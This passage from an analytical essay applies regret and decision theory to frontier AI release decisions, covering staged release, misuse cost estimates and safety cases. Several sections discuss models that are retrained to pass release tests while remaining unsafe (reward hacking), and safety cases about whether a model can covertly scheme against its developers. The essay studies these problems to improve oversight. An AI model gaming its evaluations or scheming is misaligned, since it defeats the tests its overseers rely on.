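Xu and colleagues' estimator was imprecise even with 3,000 simulated people, and a developer may make only a dozen major releases over several years. If none of the 12 is a false release, the 95% upper limit on the rate of false releases is still 22%. This limit assumes the releases are independent, but successive models often share a base model, training methods and tests. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the 12 releases provide about as much information as two independent ones.

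*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that models may become dangerous within a few generations, and that new algorithms could make any forecasting record built up by then unreliable. Safeguards also change between releases, so a good outcome last year came from a combination of model and safeguards that the developer may no longer use.

Comparing each release with the previous one is also a problem because the baseline keeps changing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic in which total risk grows undetected. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than its predecessor, the last is 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

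A developer can get more cases by splitting each release into categories of harm. With 20 categories, 12 releases give 240 cases, and OpenAI's deployment simulations already provide forecasts and results in this form. This works for decisions that the developer makes category by category, such as whether to strengthen the safeguards against self-harm. It works less well for the release decision, which covers every category. A model may be worse than its predecessor in one category and better in ten, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often don't explain how to combine separate risks into one judgment. The 240 cases are also far from independent, since one change in training can affect many categories. Treating each deployment context as a case has similar limits, though a developer can release a model in one context and withhold it from another.

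Staged release adds both decisions and outcomes. If the developer chooses the early users at random, the remaining users form a fair comparison group, as in a clinical trial. There is also an argument for it that doesn't depend on learning anything. Suppose a developer gives a model to a share x of users, and that harm and benefit are proportional to x. Its regret is L × x if the model is unsafe and 1 − x if it is safe. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal, at

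x = 1 / (1 + L)

This is a special case of a result by Manski, who argues for dividing a population between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. With L = 5, the developer would release the model to 17% of users, and its largest possible regret would be 0.83 instead of the 1 it risks by holding. With L = 100, it would release to 1% of users, but its largest regret would fall only to 0.99. When a false release is that harmful, nearly all the value of a staged release must come from what the developer learns. Harm may also not be proportional to the number of users, because a single criminal among the first 1% could do most of the damage.

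### When one possible disaster dominates the sum

Expected regret multiplies each loss by its probability, so a very large loss can outweigh everything else even if it is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million units counts for 100 units, more than many ordinary benefits. Neither the probability nor the size of such a loss is likely to be well established.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempt the calculation for misuse. For each way of causing harm, they multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the average harm per success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with and without the model. In a hypothetical case, criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $1 billion. If a model raises attacks to 12,000 and the success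 rate to 12%, the total rises to $1.44 billion, so the model adds $440 million. The researchers then multiply the result by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for public access through the company's own computers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

Their inputs leave much room for dispute. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. They describe their own values for attack volumes, success rates and types of release as illustrative. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number.

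People also disagree about how large a disaster must be to count as severe. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. If someone considers the loss infinite, perhaps because it includes human extinction, expected regret can't compare any two actions that both leave some chance of it.

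However, a developer can often decide without agreement on the exact loss. It can work out how large the loss would have to be to change the decision, then check whether that figure is within the disputed range.

### Three rules that disagree

Leonard Savage introduced regret into statistics in 1951, and *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) credits Manski with bringing statistical decision theory to the choice of treatments. Much of this work uses minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule is for people who can't put credible probabilities on the possibilities.

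Safety regulators more often set fixed risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

The next table applies all three approaches to a hypothetical model with a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, an unrestricted release causes a severe accident with a loss of 100. Restrictions cut the chance of that accident to 20% but slightly reduce the benefit if the model is safe.

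| Action | Net benefit if safe | Expected net benefit if dangerous | Expected regret | Largest regret | Chance of severe accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 30 | −100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1% |
| Release with restrictions | 28 | −20 | 2.18 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 29.70 | 30 | 0 |

Unrestricted release has the lowest expected regret, because the model is very probably safe and the benefit is large. Release with restrictions has the lowest maximum regret, which depends only on the worst cases and not on the 1% probability. If the chance of a severe accident must not exceed 0.1%, the only option is to hold the model. Maximin, the rule of taking the action with the best worst case, also leads to holding, however large the benefit, as long as any release could do net harm.

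People may disagree about the loss from the accident. Under expected regret, an unrestricted release is best if the loss is below about 250, restrictions are best if it is between 250 and about 13,900, and holding is best above that. Two experts who estimate the loss at 1,000 and 10,000 would therefore both choose restrictions. Minimax regret switches from restrictions to holding at a loss of 150, far below the 13,900 at which expected regret does. The fixed limit gives the same answer for any loss, so it is useful when people can't agree on how large the loss would be.

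Each approach has a weakness that the others partly avoid. Expected regret needs a probability that may be little more than a guess. Minimax regret needs no probability, but its result depends on which possibilities the developer lists. Manski acknowledges that decision theory doesn't cover possibilities nobody has thought of. A fixed limit ignores what people lose when a developer holds back a useful model. It also needs a probability, and red teaming can't show that a rare accident is rare enough to meet the limit.

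AI companies have mostly avoided stating such limits and instead set capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as proxies for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance fully in numbers, with a severity and a probability for each risk.

A developer can combine the approaches. Many safety regulators treat the highest risks as intolerable and require operators to reduce moderate ones as far as is reasonably practicable. With a limit of 0.5%, a developer would rule out the unrestricted release in the table and then compare the other two actions by expected regret, which is lower for the restrictions. This seems a sensible way to use regret for severe risks, because a disputed estimate of the benefits could never justify exceeding the limit.

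### Whose loss counts?

A developer and the public may calculate different regrets for the same decision. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this with a game about the timing of a release. An AI company decides how long to give a new model only to defenders, who find and repair software flaws, before attackers can use it too. The defenders have more work to do than the attackers, because they must test a repair and wait for users to install it. The company chooses the delay that maximises

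benefit to defenders − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

The researchers set most of the attackers' and defenders' abilities by asking a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, to interpret benchmark results. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best delay before public release was 24 weeks. This improved the defenders' position by 3.48 units compared with immediate public release and cost the company 1.2. Giving the model to both sides at once, or to neither, gave defenders no lead. Some delay was best in 80% to 95% of simulations for each of four successive model launches, but the best length depends on a cost the researchers had to assume.

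Landolt and colleagues point out that a company weighs its own cost of delay, so it can choose a shorter delay than would be best for society. They leave the derivation to future work, but this could easily happen when a delay sends customers to a rival, because the lost sales matter far more to the company than to society. The company could also delay too long, because the model leaves out the benefits that ordinary users miss during a delay, and a company captures only part of those in sales. The model also rests on the generous assumption that the company counts every benefit to defenders as its own.

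Calculating regret doesn't settle whose losses should count, but an analyst can calculate it under more than one set of losses. Manski quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who considered it legitimate to examine the consequences of value judgments "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". A developer could publish the regret of its rule under its own losses and under an estimate of everyone's losses. The conflict of interest affects the decision only if the two calculations favour different actions, in which case outsiders have a good reason to want a say in it.

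### Training towards the proxy

Once a test decides whether a model can be released, developers have a reason to train models to pass it. In the one-in-ten example, the tests flag 80 of 100 unsafe models and 90 of 900 safe ones. Suppose the developer retrains the 170 flagged models until they all pass, and that retraining makes 40 of the 80 unsafe ones safe while the other 40 pass the tests but remain unsafe.

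| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 830 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe models among them | 20 (2.4%) | 60 (6%) |
| Loss per model if L = 5 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Retraining repaired half of the flagged unsafe models and ended all the false holds, but the loss still rose by more than half. At this loss ratio, retraining raises the loss if more than 18 of the 80 flagged unsafe models learn to pass the tests without becoming safe. The developer can't tell from the tests how many have done so, because every retrained model passes. A regret estimate based on earlier releases would also be out of date, because retraining changes what a pass means.

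Researchers in reinforcement learning study the same problem under the name "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high proxy reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines the correlation between proxy and true reward using the behaviour of a base policy, the system before further training. That correlation may not hold for the new behaviour that training produces. But the paper also proves that for any positive correlation, however low, there is some environment where training on the proxy with a suitable penalty leads to the best possible behaviour.

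One defence is to prepare for the worst proxy instead of trusting a particular one. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a system to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that has a given correlation with the true one. In several test environments, their worst-case results were consistently better than those of an earlier method that relied on one fixed proxy. For release decisions, a simpler defence is to keep some tests out of training and have people who don't train the model run them. This only works while the tests stay secret and the developer doesn't keep retraining the model until it passes them too.

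### Judging a decision by what was known

Even complete outcome data could be misleading about the quality of a decision. Suppose that after thorough testing, a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, and L is 100. Releasing it has an expected loss of 0.1 and holding it an expected loss of about 1, so the developer should release it. If the model proves unsafe, the developer has made a false release despite deciding well. It is more common for a poor decision to turn out well. A company that takes a 1% chance of disaster on each of ten releases has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and may take this as proof of good judgment.

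Manski's definition of regret avoids this mistake because a rule's regret depends on all the test results that might have occurred. For a given model, regret is the probability that the rule chooses the wrong action multiplied by the loss from doing so. In the one-in-ten example with L = 100, the tests pass an unsafe model 20% of the time, for a regret of 20, and flag a safe one 10% of the time, for a regret of 0.1. Averaged over one unsafe model and nine safe ones, this gives the earlier figure of 2.09. A single lucky or unlucky release changes that figure only by adding a little evidence about the error rates.

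To measure regret for a real release, outsiders need to know what the developer believed at the time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers record the decision, how they framed it, the system and its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. They would also have to list what they don't understand and show that they can explain this material, challenge it and use it to make predictions. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company and devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but haven't yet tried those tests on anyone. If the record also included the probabilities, the losses and the rejected options, others could later calculate the expected regret without relying on hindsight.

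### Safety cases

Some researchers would require a safety case instead of a single score. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it considers a system safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each claim. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because test planes don't crash. A safety case can include evidence about those decisions, which no test score measures.

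It also gives critics specific claims to challenge. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that the model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth skills of the best humans to cause such harm, and used test results to argue that it lacks at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by six outside reviewers, who each worked about a day a week for three months.

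They found counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. These accidents don't show that a scheming model could do the same, but they show that ordinary checks can miss a change that causes great damage. More tests of the model's stealth would not have revealed this gap in the argument.

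The reviewers also noted that the safety case doesn't define "severe harm", and that they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. If no decision depended on the safety case, it had no value of information for that release, even if its argument was good.

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They think much of the work on AI encourages this by focusing on the moment of deployment. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may therefore create a false sense of safety. Safety cases also usually cover only whether the risk of release is acceptable, so they leave out the loss from a false hold.

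Regret could help here by showing which claims matter most to the decision. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk into the chances that a model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it then causes an unacceptable outcome. They warn that numerical estimates would very likely be inaccurate, but even rough ones can direct a reviewer's attention. Suppose the three chances are 50%, 10% and 2%, for a total risk of 0.1%. If the outcome is 100 times as bad as a false hold, the developer should release the model if the total risk is below about 1%. Certainty that the model can scheme would only double the risk to 0.2%, so the developer should still release it. But if the safeguards are so weak that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome half the time, the risk is 2.5% and the developer should hold the model.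 Reviewers with limited time should therefore test the safeguards before debating whether the model can scheme.
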